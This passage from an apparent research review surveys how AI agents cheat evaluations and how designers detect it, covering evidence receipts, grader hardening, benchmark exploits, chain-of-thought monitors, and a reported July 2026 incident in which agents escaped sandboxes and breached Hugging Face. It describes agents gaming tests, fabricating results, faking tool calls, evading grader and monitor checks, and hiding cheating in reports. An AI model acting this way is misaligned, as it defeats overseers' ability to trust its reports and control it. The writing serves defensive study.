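NabaOS wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses. Basu gives the overall detection rate as 91%, but the six kinds of error were equally common, and their detection rates average 87%. Both figures are well above the 45% Basu got by asking a model the same question twice and looking for differences. Asking twice also added three to five seconds and about three cents per request, while the receipts added about 12 milliseconds and no charge.

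These rates are probably optimistic for real agents. The procedure created each invented call by inserting a reference to an ID that didn't exist, which is about the easiest version to catch. A real agent might cite no receipt, or cite a genuine one from a different call. The benchmark also doesn't test omissions. The runtime keeps every receipt, so a checker can find the ones the agent didn't cite, but an uncited receipt doesn't show that the agent was dishonest, because an honest agent that makes hundreds of calls will leave most of them out of its report.

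If one report in 20 contains an invention, and the detector catches 87% of those but also flags 4% of the others, almost half of all flags will be wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to check the tool's output, but not enough to conclude that the agent invented it. Of the reports that pass, fewer than 1% will contain an invention, compared with 5% of all reports.

### Why not prove the computation?

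A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that they did a computation correctly without revealing the data they used. Other researchers have built such proofs for language models that let a user confirm which model produced an answer. Basu prefers receipts because the proofs take minutes per query and need specialised graphics chips. The proofs also don't establish whether a model's report is true. A model that falsely reports five passes may have computed that report correctly, and the proof will confirm only the computation.

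That last objection would hold even if proofs took no time or compute. But the comparison is slightly unfair to proofs, because a receipt is only as trustworthy as whoever runs the runtime and holds the key, and a proof doesn't need that trust. Basu accepts that the two methods serve different purposes and could be used together.

### Checkers that look up the source themselves

NabaOS relies on the model to label its claims, but 8% to 15% of responses lacked the labels, depending on the model. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru et al., 2026) describes Sauron, a system that removes the agent from this step and grades a finished run against a list of criteria. One model searches the transcript and the final state of the files, then proposes claims, each with the exact place where its evidence should be. A separate verifier retrieves the content from that place, and the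 claim fails if nothing is there. The verifier compares exact values mechanically and passes anything that needs interpretation to another model, which sees only the claim and the retrieved text. A criterion counts as met only when verified claims support it.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent replied "Done—report updated" after working on a household budget. The report it saved listed $1,147 in Amazon spending, but the account data it had retrieved showed $1,832.48. A grader that opened only the report would have found no sign of the discrepancy.

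Sanayei and colleagues tested Sauron on 100 runs of Opus 4.8 as a personal assistant, using human judgments on 2,586 criteria. Sauron's F1 score for finding unmet criteria was 0.96, compared with 0.92 for the best rival, and it cost about $3 per run, 23% less than that rival. Its lead was larger, 0.97 to 0.90, on criteria about what the agent did rather than what it delivered. A grader that read only the agent's answer scored 0.65. In a separate test with inserted faults, including fabricated claims, Sauron caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the matching clean runs.

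Access to the transcript wasn't enough. One rival grader could read both the transcript and the files and scored only 0.52, although its designers built it for code generation. All the runs were fixed in advance, so no agent could learn what Sauron misses.

A checker can also retrieve genuine evidence that belongs to something else, such as a test log from before the agent's last change. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, deal with this by computing one hash over all the pieces together:

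joint hash = hash(record of the run, the claim, the claim's position in the answer, the cited passages, the versions of the sources)

If someone moves a receipt to another claim, another run or a newer version of a source, the hash no longer matches. The check caught 1,275 of 1,280 attempted substitutions. When the citations and the record of the run were both valid but not linked, a checker caught only 18% of receipts moved to a different claim. Giving both the same run number raised this to 23%, and using the joint hash raised it to 99%. Creating and checking a receipt takes about two milliseconds.

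### True outputs and the claims made from them

An intact receipt doesn't show that the cited passage supports the claim, and Hu and colleagues treat these as separate questions. Their simplest support check drops single characters, then accepts a claim if at least half of its remaining words appear in the passage. Suppose the log reads "4 tests passed, 1 failed" and the agent claims "5 tests passed". The check drops the digits, finds both "tests" and "passed" in the log, and accepts the claim.

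Hu and colleagues included 16 similar misleading claims, and the word check accepted all of them, though the integrity checks rejected all 144 receipts with altered hashes, quotations, event orders or similar details. A stricter check that also looks for conflicting numbers, names and negations did much better. On 384 pairs of claims and passages that people had judged independently, it wrongly accepted 7.3% of the unsupported claims, and 9.4% when the errors were of kinds that were new to it. Those rates are low enough to be useful, but an agent that can try many wordings will eventually find one that passes.

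### Asking what a call is for

The harness in *EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) refuses to run a shell command unless the model declares which of seven types of act it is and gives a reason. Three of the types, gathering information, testing a hypothesis and verifying finished work, shouldn't change any files. The harness compares the files before and after the command, and records a contradiction if the agent declared one of these three types but the command changed a file. It stores the declaration, the full output and the changes in a journal outside the agent's workspace, so an agent that later reports a test run can't make up the result without contradicting the journal.

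The researchers ran two open models, Qwen3-235B and Mistral Large 3, on ImpossibleBench's programming-contest problems, which an agent can pass only by cheating. Of 400 completed runs, 49 involved cheating. The journal exposed 44 of these (90%), but comparing it with the files added very little. The comparison found a contradiction in three runs, and in all three the agent had already disclosed the cheating in its reasons. One agent described replacing a formula with "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests".

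The comparison found so little partly because of how the agents made their changes. In 33 of the 49 runs, they fitted their code to the faulty test, always through the file-editing tool. The harness labels every use of that tool as a change, so the agent can't mislabel it. More fundamentally, an agent is supposed to change the code, and adding a special case does that, so a true declaration can match the effect even when the work is wrong.

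In the five runs that escaped, the agents gave vague or incomplete reasons. Three edited a test and explained only that the test was incorrect. To get the 90% figure, Bobadilla and colleagues first identified the cheating runs by other means, then had two people judge whether the stated reasons disclosed the cheating, so it isn't a detection rate in the usual sense. They didn't measure how often the reasons in honest runs would look suspicious, or how much the agents would have disclosed without the requirement.

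An agent can also misstate why it used a tool without leaving any trace in the files. GPT-5.1 sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting the action as a web search. Neither a calculation nor a search changes the files, so only someone who looked at what the model had typed into the browser would notice.

### Genuine receipts from the agent's own tools

Basu acknowledges that a receipt is still valid if the tool returns wrong data. This is a modest problem in NabaOS's typical uses, where the agent searches a user's email with a program that somebody else wrote and that is usually right. Of the claims that the system marked "Fully Verified", 98.7% were correct, and most of the rest were wrong because the tool's output was wrong.

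That figure doesn't apply to coding agents, which write many of the programs they run. If an agent runs a script it wrote that prints "5 passed" without testing anything, the runtime will accurately record that a command ran and printed those words. The checker has then relied on a program without establishing who wrote it. Repeating the command doesn't help, because the script will print the same words. Basu's receipts make this harder to notice because they hold only a hash of the input, and nobody can read the script from that.

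The agent can also mislead by choosing which inputs to give a real tool. For example, it can run the date function on four pairs of dates that the function handles correctly, then cite the four right answers. The tool, inputs and outputs are all real, and every field of the receipt is accurate. To spot the problem, a checker needs to see the inputs and have some idea of which ones matter.

Designers can deal with the script by treating a receipt as test evidence only if the agent did not write or modify the program that produced it. The receipt would have to identify the test program, the test files and the version of the code under test, as a detailed log entry does. Output from the agent's own scripts would count only as a statement by the agent. This is a little unfair to honest agents, which often write good tests, but a grader can read those tests and run them separately.

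## What must the sandbox and the grader keep out of the agent's reach?

An agent can influence a test program it didn't write. It may be able to change a configuration file the program reads, the clock that times the run, or the file that stores the score. Designers therefore have to protect the whole path from the submitted code to the final score.

### The trust boundary

The trust boundary separates what the agent can change from what the grader relies on. The agent should not be able to change anything the grader relies on except the work it submits. It also shouldn't be able to read hidden tests or finished solutions, because it could fit its code to the tests or copy the solutions without tampering with anything.

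| Part of the path | What the grader relies on it for | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Task files | Stating the problem without giving away the answer | Remove finished solutions, project history and spare copies of the code |
| Test runner | Running every test and reporting each result | Use a clean copy that the agent never had access to |
| Configuration | Setting which tests run and under what conditions | Restore all of it along with the test files |
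| Exit status (a number that a program returns when it ends, usually 0 for success) | Showing that the run succeeded | Also require a result from every expected test |
| Clock | Measuring the running time | Keep it outside the timed process and use fresh inputs |
| Network | Keeping published answers and other agents out of reach | Block it or allow only named services |
| Scoring code | Turning results into a score | Run it elsewhere and treat the agent's answer only as data |
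| Stored results | Reporting the score of this submission | Keep them where the agent can't write, with a hash of the submission |

Configuration is easy to overlook. *The Verification Horizon* lists library versions, timeouts, retries and test selection among the things that agents alter. If an agent uses a configuration file to drop the date function's fifth test, the grader records four passes and no failures, even though the test files are read-only.

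A grader can also wrongly treat a missing result as a success. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, used to count a run with no test results as a pass, according to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. The fix is to "fail closed", giving no credit unless every expected test reports a pass.

### Why restoring the tests did not protect SWE-bench

SWE-bench's grader applies the agent's patch inside a container, runs the tests there and reads the results that the test program prints. It restores the listed test files before scoring but keeps the patch's changes to other files, some of which can alter the reported results.

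*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* demonstrates the flaw with a patch that fixes nothing but makes almost every task count as solved. Running the tests in a new container wouldn't prevent this, because the grader has to apply the patch there too.

The paper's auditing system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to look for flaws of this kind. It maps where an agent's work can affect the grader, searches for flaws, then builds and runs an exploit. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official scoring process and use only information and actions available to an agent during a normal run.

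When run on ten popular benchmarks, BenchJack got near-perfect scores on nine without solving a single task. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks were too varied for one exploit to cover. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in all, most of which affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark.

### What the repairs achieved

A second coding agent then tried to repair each benchmark. Its repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but when BenchJack searched again, it often found new ones. Only four of the repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. These are some of the results after one round:

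| Benchmark | Tasks still exploitable | What the repaired grader still relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 95% | Programs on a machine that the agent fully controlled |
| SkillsBench | 90% | Tests run in the agent's own environment |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80% | Results printed by a process that also ran the agent's code |
| NetArena | 69% | An answer that the grader executed as code |
| SWE-bench Pro | 23% | Printed results, although a program outside the container interpreted them |
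| OSWorld | 8% | A bare statement that a task was impossible |
| WebArena | 6% | Finding a short correct answer anywhere in a long response |

The repaired grader for SWE-bench Verified rejected patches that touched certain kinds of configuration file and checked that each reported result had the right form. It also stored a hash of the submission with each saved report, so an agent couldn't plant a report in advance. No later exploit bypassed the hash check. The ban on certain files failed because the project's ordinary code runs in the same process as the tests and can also affect the report.

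The repairs to SWE-bench Pro went further. They made the agent's work area read-only during the tests, cut off the network, and interpreted the results on the host. BenchJack still exploited 171 of the 731 tasks, including 64% of the Python tasks and none of the 465 others. The exploit depended on a Python test program, so the lack of exploits in other languages may partly reflect where BenchJack searched for them.

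According to the paper, the best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the grader read data from a different user account, process or container than the agent's. SkillsBench supports this on a small scale. Nine of its 88 tasks resisted the second attack, and all nine had task-specific repairs, such as running the agent's function in a separate process.

Several graders executed the agent's answer as code, which was a mistake. AgentBench's repaired grader reads the answer only as data, and that repair worked. NetArena's grader still executed the answer and only restricted what it could do, which left most of its tasks exploitable.

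The researchers then ran further rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks with the soundest designs. Within three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no working exploits in those two after the repairs, but a stronger attacker might. The audit also doesn't show how often ordinary agents would use these exploits. BenchJack was looking for flaws and could study the grader's code, which an agent working on a task often can't.

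The results are a good reason to test a repair with a new attack. If the researchers had only rerun the old exploit, they would have concluded that SWE-bench Verified was nearly secure.

### Answers left in the workspace

Whereas BenchJack looks for what an agent could exploit, Shao, Chen and colleagues (*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, 2026) examined what agents did in 2,385 recorded runs from 15 benchmarks. They call an evaluation protocol valid if an agent needs the intended ability to earn the score. To count a shortcut, a language-model judge had to establish from the run's evidence that the benchmark made it available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. Reading a hidden file without using it would not count.

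In one task from SWE-bench Pro, the agent had to repair Ansible, a tool for managing computers. The container held the official fix and the hidden tests. The agent ran those tests and confirmed that its files matched the fix byte for byte. The designers had relied on the agent not finding files that it was free to read. Another task's identifier pointed to the public change that contained the answer.

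The judge found misleading scores in 67.0% of runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, and in 24 of 36 runs on AutoLab, which covers research and engineering. On Frontier Science, the agents mostly found the paper behind a question and copied its solution. Rates elsewhere were at most 21.7%, and five sets of runs had no cases. The researchers had preselected suspicious runs for five of the benchmarks, so these percentages aren't estimates for whole benchmarks. On 53 runs that people had labelled, the judge caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 honest ones.

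Shao and colleagues measure the damage as the score with the shortcut minus the score without it:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended)

In five cases that allowed a fair comparison, *G* ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest value came from a task to summarise a chapter. The agent read the chapter and stopped without submitting anything, and the grader gave it full marks. The agent hadn't tried to cheat, so training it to be more honest wouldn't have corrected the score. An easy test from BenchJack's checklist for designers would catch this fault. Designers run an agent that submits empty answers and investigate every task on which it scores above zero.

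Timing measurements can also be misleading. In a case that Shao and colleagues constructed, a harness warmed up a program and then timed it on the same inputs. The program saved its answers during the warm-up, so the harness timed a lookup instead of the calculation and measured about 0.009 milliseconds. The designers had assumed that nothing would carry over between the phases. New inputs and a reset between the phases would fix this.

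Leaked solutions affect training as well as evaluation. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes agents that copied fixes from a project's history, leftover build files, and a second copy of the source code. The developers removed all three, and they isolated and restored the protected test files.

### How much hardening reduces cheating

Thaman compared agents' behaviour on two versions of the Reward Hacking Benchmark. The ordinary version followed common practice, with grading scripts in the workspace and related data next to the agent's input files. The hardened version removed access to unnecessary files, protected the files that affected evaluation, and rejected malformed output. It also checked each step of a task and randomised intermediate results.

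| | Ordinary environment | Hardened environment |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with an exploit | 6.5% | 0.8% |
| Tasks completed correctly | 83.2% | 82.8% |

The small drop in correct work could easily be due to chance. Of the individual measures, stricter evaluation boundaries (protected files, strict output formats and failing closed) lowered the exploit rate most, by 41.5%, slightly more than restricted file access did. If those two measures worked independently, together they would remove about 63% of exploits, well short of what the full set of measures achieved.

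One task required the agent to find certain records in a large log, which took about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 noticed a folder that held the grader's index and copied the answers from it in two steps. When Thaman made the folder unavailable, o3 solved the task honestly.

In another task, the agent had to train a small model and report its accuracy. The submission script checked only that the report contained numbers and that a model file existed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file, which the script accepted. Thaman's main grader caught this because it ran outside the sandbox and recomputed the results on hidden data.

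The 0.8% figure may be too low. Thaman counted exploits using fixed rules about commands and file access, which could miss a new kind of exploit, and hardening gives agents a reason to look for one. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but that sample is too small to rule out rare ones.

Harder tasks also led to more exploits. On versions where an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls instead of 12, with the same opportunities to cheat, o3's exploit rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from zero to 1.8%. All 13 models are now old, and none had trained in the hardened environment, so the experiment can't show whether the gain from hardening would survive training.

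### Putting the grader somewhere else

These results point to a design in which the agent hands over its work and has no further influence on how the grader checks it:

1. Before the run, the designers remove solutions, project history and hidden tests from the agent's environment.
2. The agent works in a sandbox with read-only tests and little or no network access.
3. When the agent finishes, the host stops the sandbox and copies out only the files that the task asked for.
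4. The grader puts those files into a fresh environment with the original tests and configuration.
5. A separate program supplies the inputs, measures the time and compares the outputs with the expected values.
6. The hidden tests, scoring code, stored results and signing keys stay on a machine that neither the agent nor its code can reach.

Stopping the sandbox before copying the files prevents a program the agent left running from changing them during the check. Ghosh's *Truthgate* experiment followed much of this design, keeping the signing program and the hidden tests on the host.

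The separate program in step 5 addresses the problem that remained after SWE-bench's repairs. For the date function, it would send two dates to a process that runs the agent's code, then compare the returned number with an expected value stored only in the separate program. The agent's code can return a different number, but it can't write the result of the comparison.

This separation is easy when code takes plain inputs and returns plain outputs, but much harder for a large project whose tests call internal functions and inspect objects in memory. Those tests have to share a process with the agent's code. Designers could rewrite them to check the program from outside, but this takes work and may lose some detail. Until they do, a pass on these projects is weaker evidence than a pass on the date function.

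None of this makes the tests more thorough. If the agent can read the five tests, it can still special-case them, so the design also needs hidden tests.

### How this compares with NIST's advice

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the records of its past evaluation runs and reports finding both leaked solutions and agents that gamed the grader. Its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, published in late 2025, recommends protecting the files used in scoring, adding checks that the agent doesn't know about and removing leaked solutions. CAISI also decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline.

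CAISI cites SWE-bench Verified's resetting of the unit tests as an example of how to protect scoring. Resetting stops an agent from gaining by editing those tests, but BenchJack's later audit showed that the agent could still alter the results. In its checklist, BenchJack tells designers to run the evaluation code outside the agent's container.

A sandbox can't settle what counts as cheating, which CAISI's *Background* defines by what the evaluator intended, whether or not the agent broke an explicit rule. An agent that finds a solution in its workspace may reasonably think that using it is allowed. CAISI therefore advises evaluators to state every rule they will enforce, and no others. In one of its own prompts, CAISI had forbidden agents to look up any extra information about a software flaw, although it considered it reasonable to download the software and inspect it.

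Evaluators should also publish their settings, because two scores from the same benchmark can measure different things if the settings differ. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and it learned of the difference only by reading other evaluators' transcripts.

### Agents that look for another way

Blocking one route to the answer can lead an agent to look for another. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening while Alibaba's Qwen team trained a coding model. The tasks came from public software projects whose fixes were available online. The team removed the later versions of each project and its links to the online original, which was standard protection at the time. Later in training, agents began trying to restore those links or download the project's history in other ways.

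The team left the network available because agents also used it to install software and read documentation. It blocked any command that combined a link to a code repository with the name of a network tool, and told the agent that the action was prohibited. After reading a selection of runs, the team reported that the cheating had been "effectively eliminated". The model kept improving with the block in place, and its average run grew from 50 turns to 130.

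The report doesn't say how many runs the team read. Its rule checks the wording of a command, not the connection it makes, so the rule has the same weakness as the list of forbidden files in SWE-bench Verified. A network filter that allows only named services would be harder to get around.

CAISI's offline policy avoids the problem, but agents then need another source of software packages. CAISI found that installing packages was the most common use of the internet in its evaluations. Designers can install the packages in advance or provide an internal service that supplies them. OpenAI chose an internal service, which became the weak point in a serious incident in July 2026.

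Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*, reported that two models escaped from a controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to cheat on an evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the evaluation tested whether agents could exploit software flaws. The sandboxes could not access the internet directly, but they shared a package service that could. Agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the service to exchange messages and reach the internet, and some looked for solutions on other companies' systems.

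In early July, OpenAI blocked a known route and rebuilt the service before it understood how far the agents had got. The rebuilt service was running by 8 July, and agents regained internet access through it the same day.

The incident shows that a boundary around each sandbox is incomplete if the sandboxes share a service. Every agent could write to that service, so a discovery by one agent could help the others. OpenAI has since made its sandboxes more isolated and added network controls meant to keep working even if an attacker takes over one service.

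The choice of tasks contributed to the incident. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Most agents already had the required answer through cheating, but they believed that the grader would check how they had found it, and they kept going for days. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the extra intrusion did not raise their scores.

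The evaluation also ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. In later tests, ChatGPT's instructions and harness reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. So the incident is strong evidence that capable agents can get past a sandbox, but we can infer little from it about how often they would try under normal conditions.

### Can hardening keep pace?

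There is a good argument that patching will eventually fail. People find and close exploits one at a time, while training searches for new ones automatically, and that search gets stronger with each generation of models. Longer tasks and more tools also give agents more actions to try. Training gets more feedback than designers do, because every attempt produces a reward, while designers learn about an exploit only when someone recognises it.

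So far, though, hardening has removed most of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark while barely hindering honest work, and a few rounds of repair have greatly improved benchmarks with sound designs. Many of the flaws were basic, such as a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission, so designers can still do a lot before they reach the limits of hardening.

The argument is strongest against repairs that block known exploits, since a list of forbidden files or commands has to cover every route. Moving the comparison to another machine closes all the routes that depend on sharing a process with the grader, including those nobody has discovered. Defenders then have to secure a small number of connections rather than block thousands of possible tricks. But the software running those connections also has flaws, as OpenAI found, and agents are getting better at finding them.

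None of these experiments settles the question. Thaman tested finished models, and BenchJack's attacks ran for only a few rounds. The Qwen team trained a model against its block but judged the outcome by reading runs. A better test would train successively stronger models in the same hardened environment and count exploits with a method the training didn't use. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns unless evaluations develop along with the models.

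Designers may not need a perfect barrier, because an agent has little reason to tamper if honest work is easier. In the earlier example with invented costs, success earns 1 and honest effort costs 0.1. If the grader never catches tampering and honest work succeeds with probability *p*, tampering at cost *k* pays when

1 − *k* > *p* − 0.1

If the agent has a 95% chance of succeeding honestly, hardening has to raise the cost of tampering above 0.15 to deter it. At 30%, the cost has to exceed 0.8. If the task is impossible and stopping earns nothing, the agent does better by tampering at any cost below 1. If it instead earns 0.5 for correctly reporting that the task is impossible, it does better by tampering only when the cost is below 0.5. Rewarding that report can therefore deter tampering as much as a much stronger sandbox would. OpenAI is now training models with graders that reward them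 for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

Designers could develop this into a formal right of appeal. An agent that thinks a task is impossible, or that a test is wrong, would submit easily checked evidence, such as the name of a missing file, and state the probability that its appeal will succeed. The reward for the appeal could depend on the Brier score, the squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If the appeal fails, an agent that gave it a 90% chance incurs a penalty of 0.81, compared with 0.04 if it gave a 20% chance, so it gains nothing by exaggerating. Designers would also have to include some tasks they know are impossible, to check that agents don't stay silent.

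Such a system would also have a first verifier that keeps an archive of past exploits and looks for new ones. Disputed cases would go to a separate verifier with more time and information, and the hardest would go to a person. Random audits would cover undisputed runs, since an agent and a verifier can develop the same blind spot.

Nobody has reported a test of the complete system, and the evidence for its parts is mixed. Zhong and colleagues found that the option to stop and flag an impossible task helped much more with GPT-5 than with Claude Opus 4.1. A verifier that gets credit for finding faults could invent requirements and reject good work, which is another reason to allow appeals. The highest verifier can still be wrong. If an agent could write to the files that hold that verifier's rulings, it could forge them as easily as a test log, so the verifier and its files would need the same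 protection as the grader.

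## Does the agent's reasoning or final report reveal the tampering?

An evidence requirement might also expose tampering indirectly, because an agent that has to reason from its evidence in writing may have to write down that it altered the evidence, and a reader could then notice. For example, an agent that changes the date function's fifth expected value from 2 to 1 might explain the edit in its reasoning or mention it in its final report.

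The requirement doesn't force the agent to mention the edit, so the hope that it will depends on how models tend to work. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary language, before they act. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues explain why this text could reveal a hack in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025). Once a model has written that it might skip some tests, it is more likely to skip them than to write a real fix. If planning a hack in words helps the model carry it out, training will reinforce the plan along with the hack.

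### Reading the reasoning of a model in training

Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o monitor a stronger model while it trained on coding tasks. The stronger model found two hacks that worked in nearly every task. One worked because the grader accepted runs that ended before all the tests ran, and the other because the grader didn't count skipped tests as failures.

| What the monitor read | Early endings caught | Skipped tests caught | Both hacks together |
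|---|---|---|---|
| Actions and outputs | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| Actions, outputs and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% |

The researchers identified the true cases with a simple text search, which works only for hacks that someone already knows about. The 95% is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor catches hacks that nobody had noticed. But the monitor did help find new ones. It flagged the skipped tests before the researchers noticed them, and it caught an agent recovering a reference solution from files that the designers had failed to remove. In a separate experiment, the researchers made a reasoning monitor part of the reward, and the agent kept hacking but its reasoning no longer revealed it.

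Later work found a smaller advantage from reading the reasoning. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,632 runs in which Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 hacked command-line tasks. A language-model judge ranked a hack as more suspicious than an honest run about 97% of the time with access to the reasoning and 92% without it.

Part of that difference arose because the researchers had asked the agents to hack, and the agents mentioned this request in their reasoning. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), which uses the same runs, reports a figure of 95% when the judge saw the reasoning but not the request, so the reasoning itself accounts for about three percentage points. Small differences on this measure can matter a lot in practice. When the judge could wrongly flag no more than 5% of honest runs, removing the request lowered the share of hacks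 it caught from 82% to 62%.

### Open reasoning in the July 2026 incident

The agents that broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes in July 2026 made little effort to hide their intentions in their reasoning, and OpenAI describes them as "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the grader. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts from roughly 1,300 agents and found that at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls, in which the transcript showed one command but the agent had arranged for another to run.

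In one test of this method, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". Someone who read only the tool calls would have seen a strange result without an explanation, but in its reasoning the agent noted with excitement that the fake had worked. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests like this one, and they acknowledge that they could have missed more careful fakes.

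OpenAI reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. The two reports may be describing different records, but this is not clear from either report.

How openly the agents reasoned may have depended on whether they expected their reasoning to be checked. They were trying to fool an automated scorer, and they seem to have assumed that it would check their actions and ignore their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why the agents assumed this, but suggest that it may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training on the reasoning. An agent that expected the scorer to read its reasoning might write less.

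OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI expanded the monitor after the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious network activity from an earlier run of the same evaluation, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

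### Cheating that the agent doesn't discuss

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports less encouraging results from 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers tests in which a model must break into a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters. Each test limits which systems and methods are allowed. AISI counted an action as cheating if it fell outside those limits and served as a shortcut to the goal.

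No prompt encouraged cheating, but every model that AISI tested tried it in some runs. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than less capable ones.

When AISI asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not reliably admit it, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed. AISI thinks these models may have misunderstood what was allowed. That explanation is reasonable, since an agent told to hack one machine could easily misjudge whether the machine next to it is also in scope.

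The models also often cheated without reasoning about it. Claude Opus 4.7 decides how much to reason before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI flagged. In other runs, a model considered in its reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. That reasoning is useful to a monitor even though it didn't stop the model.

One test was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. The model kept looking for a way to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI says it could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

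AISI treats its cheating rates as minimums, because the language model that labelled the runs may have missed some cases. That model read the reasoning as well as the actions, so it probably missed cheating without any reasoning most often, and the true share of such cheating could be higher. The analysis of reasoning leaves out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, because AISI didn't have full access to their reasoning. Most of the cheating involved forbidden access, so the results may not apply to agents that edit tests or invent outputs.

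### What cheating agents tell the user

Ozer and Nti studied behaviour much closer to evidence tampering. Two language-model judges compared the agent's reasoning, code and final report for each of the 467 attempts in which agents cheated on a faulty test. The table counts a behaviour only when both judges found it.

| Model | Called its own approach a hack or cheating in its reasoning | Explained the conflict clearly in its report | Recognised the conflict but did not disclose it |
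|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31% | 18% | 31% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 35% | 36% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 42% | 29% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 0% | 82% |
| Kimi K3 | 57% | 84% | 0% |
| All five | 34% | 30% | 34% |

In 97% of these attempts, the agent's reasoning recognised that the test contradicted the specification. That sounds ideal for a monitor, but it doesn't separate cheating agents from honest ones. The two Claude models never cheated, and they also noticed the conflict, since they reported it in 238 of 240 attempts. An agent that calls its own approach a hack gives a clearer sign, but only about a third of the cheating agents did so. (The figures for GPT-5.6 and Gemini's reasoning are minimums, because their developers provide only summaries of it.)

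Many reports described the special case in words that made it seem harmless. In one task, a function had to convert Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the faulty test expected water to boil at 210 degrees instead of 212. GPT-5.6 considered a workaround that "feels like cheating", according to the summary of its reasoning. In its report, it told the user that the function preserved the test suite's "calibration expectation". Ozer and Nti's original keyword search found 95 reports that disclosed the conflict, while the judges found 259 that did so at least partly. A grader that searches for words such as "cheated" would miss most of these disclosures.

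Asking an agent in advance whether it would cheat doesn't help much either. GPT-5.6 turned down the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 86% of its coding attempts.

A warning that a human auditor would review every file change reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3. DeepSeek and Qwen cheated about as often as before, but they thought about detection in a much larger share of the attempts where they cheated. For Qwen, that share rose from 17% to 62%. In one of those attempts, Qwen reasoned that an auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary".

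### Reasoning that defends a choice already made

Reasoning can also mislead a reader when the model starts from the choice that training rewarded and looks for arguments to support it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to prefer one kind of option, such as a safe choice over a risky one. They gave it written principles that required the opposite. As training progressed, the model increasingly broke the principles while arguing that it was following them. In one example, the principles required the option with the highest potential reward. The model picked the guaranteed option and argued that certainty was the highest potential reward.

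Howe and Carroll had a second model rate how genuine the reasoning was. With one prompt, the rater missed about 20% of the motivated reasoning that a more capable model identified. A later prompt seems to have caused many false alarms. Showing a grader more of what the agent wrote can also make the grader less accurate. In a few cases, the rater accepted a wrong answer after reading the reasoning for it, but rejected the same answer when it saw the answer alone.

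The experiment probably exaggerates the problem. Most of the prompts told the model to state its preference first and then explain how each principle supported it, which encourages this kind of argument. Instructions that were less leading still produced a meaningful increase.

Coding agents produce similar arguments. In one of Ozer and Nti's runs, DeepSeek edited a test file it had been told not to modify, after reasoning that the ban was meant for "the normal case" and that this test had a bug. The test did have a bug, so a grader would have had to accept that claim and still reject the claim that the ban didn't apply.

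### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needed

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method for finding hidden shortcuts without relying on the model's account of them. It assumes that a shortcut takes less work than the task, so a model that uses one should be able to give the rewarded answer after only a little of its reasoning.

1. Take a finished response and cut off its reasoning at several points.
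2. At each point, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward.
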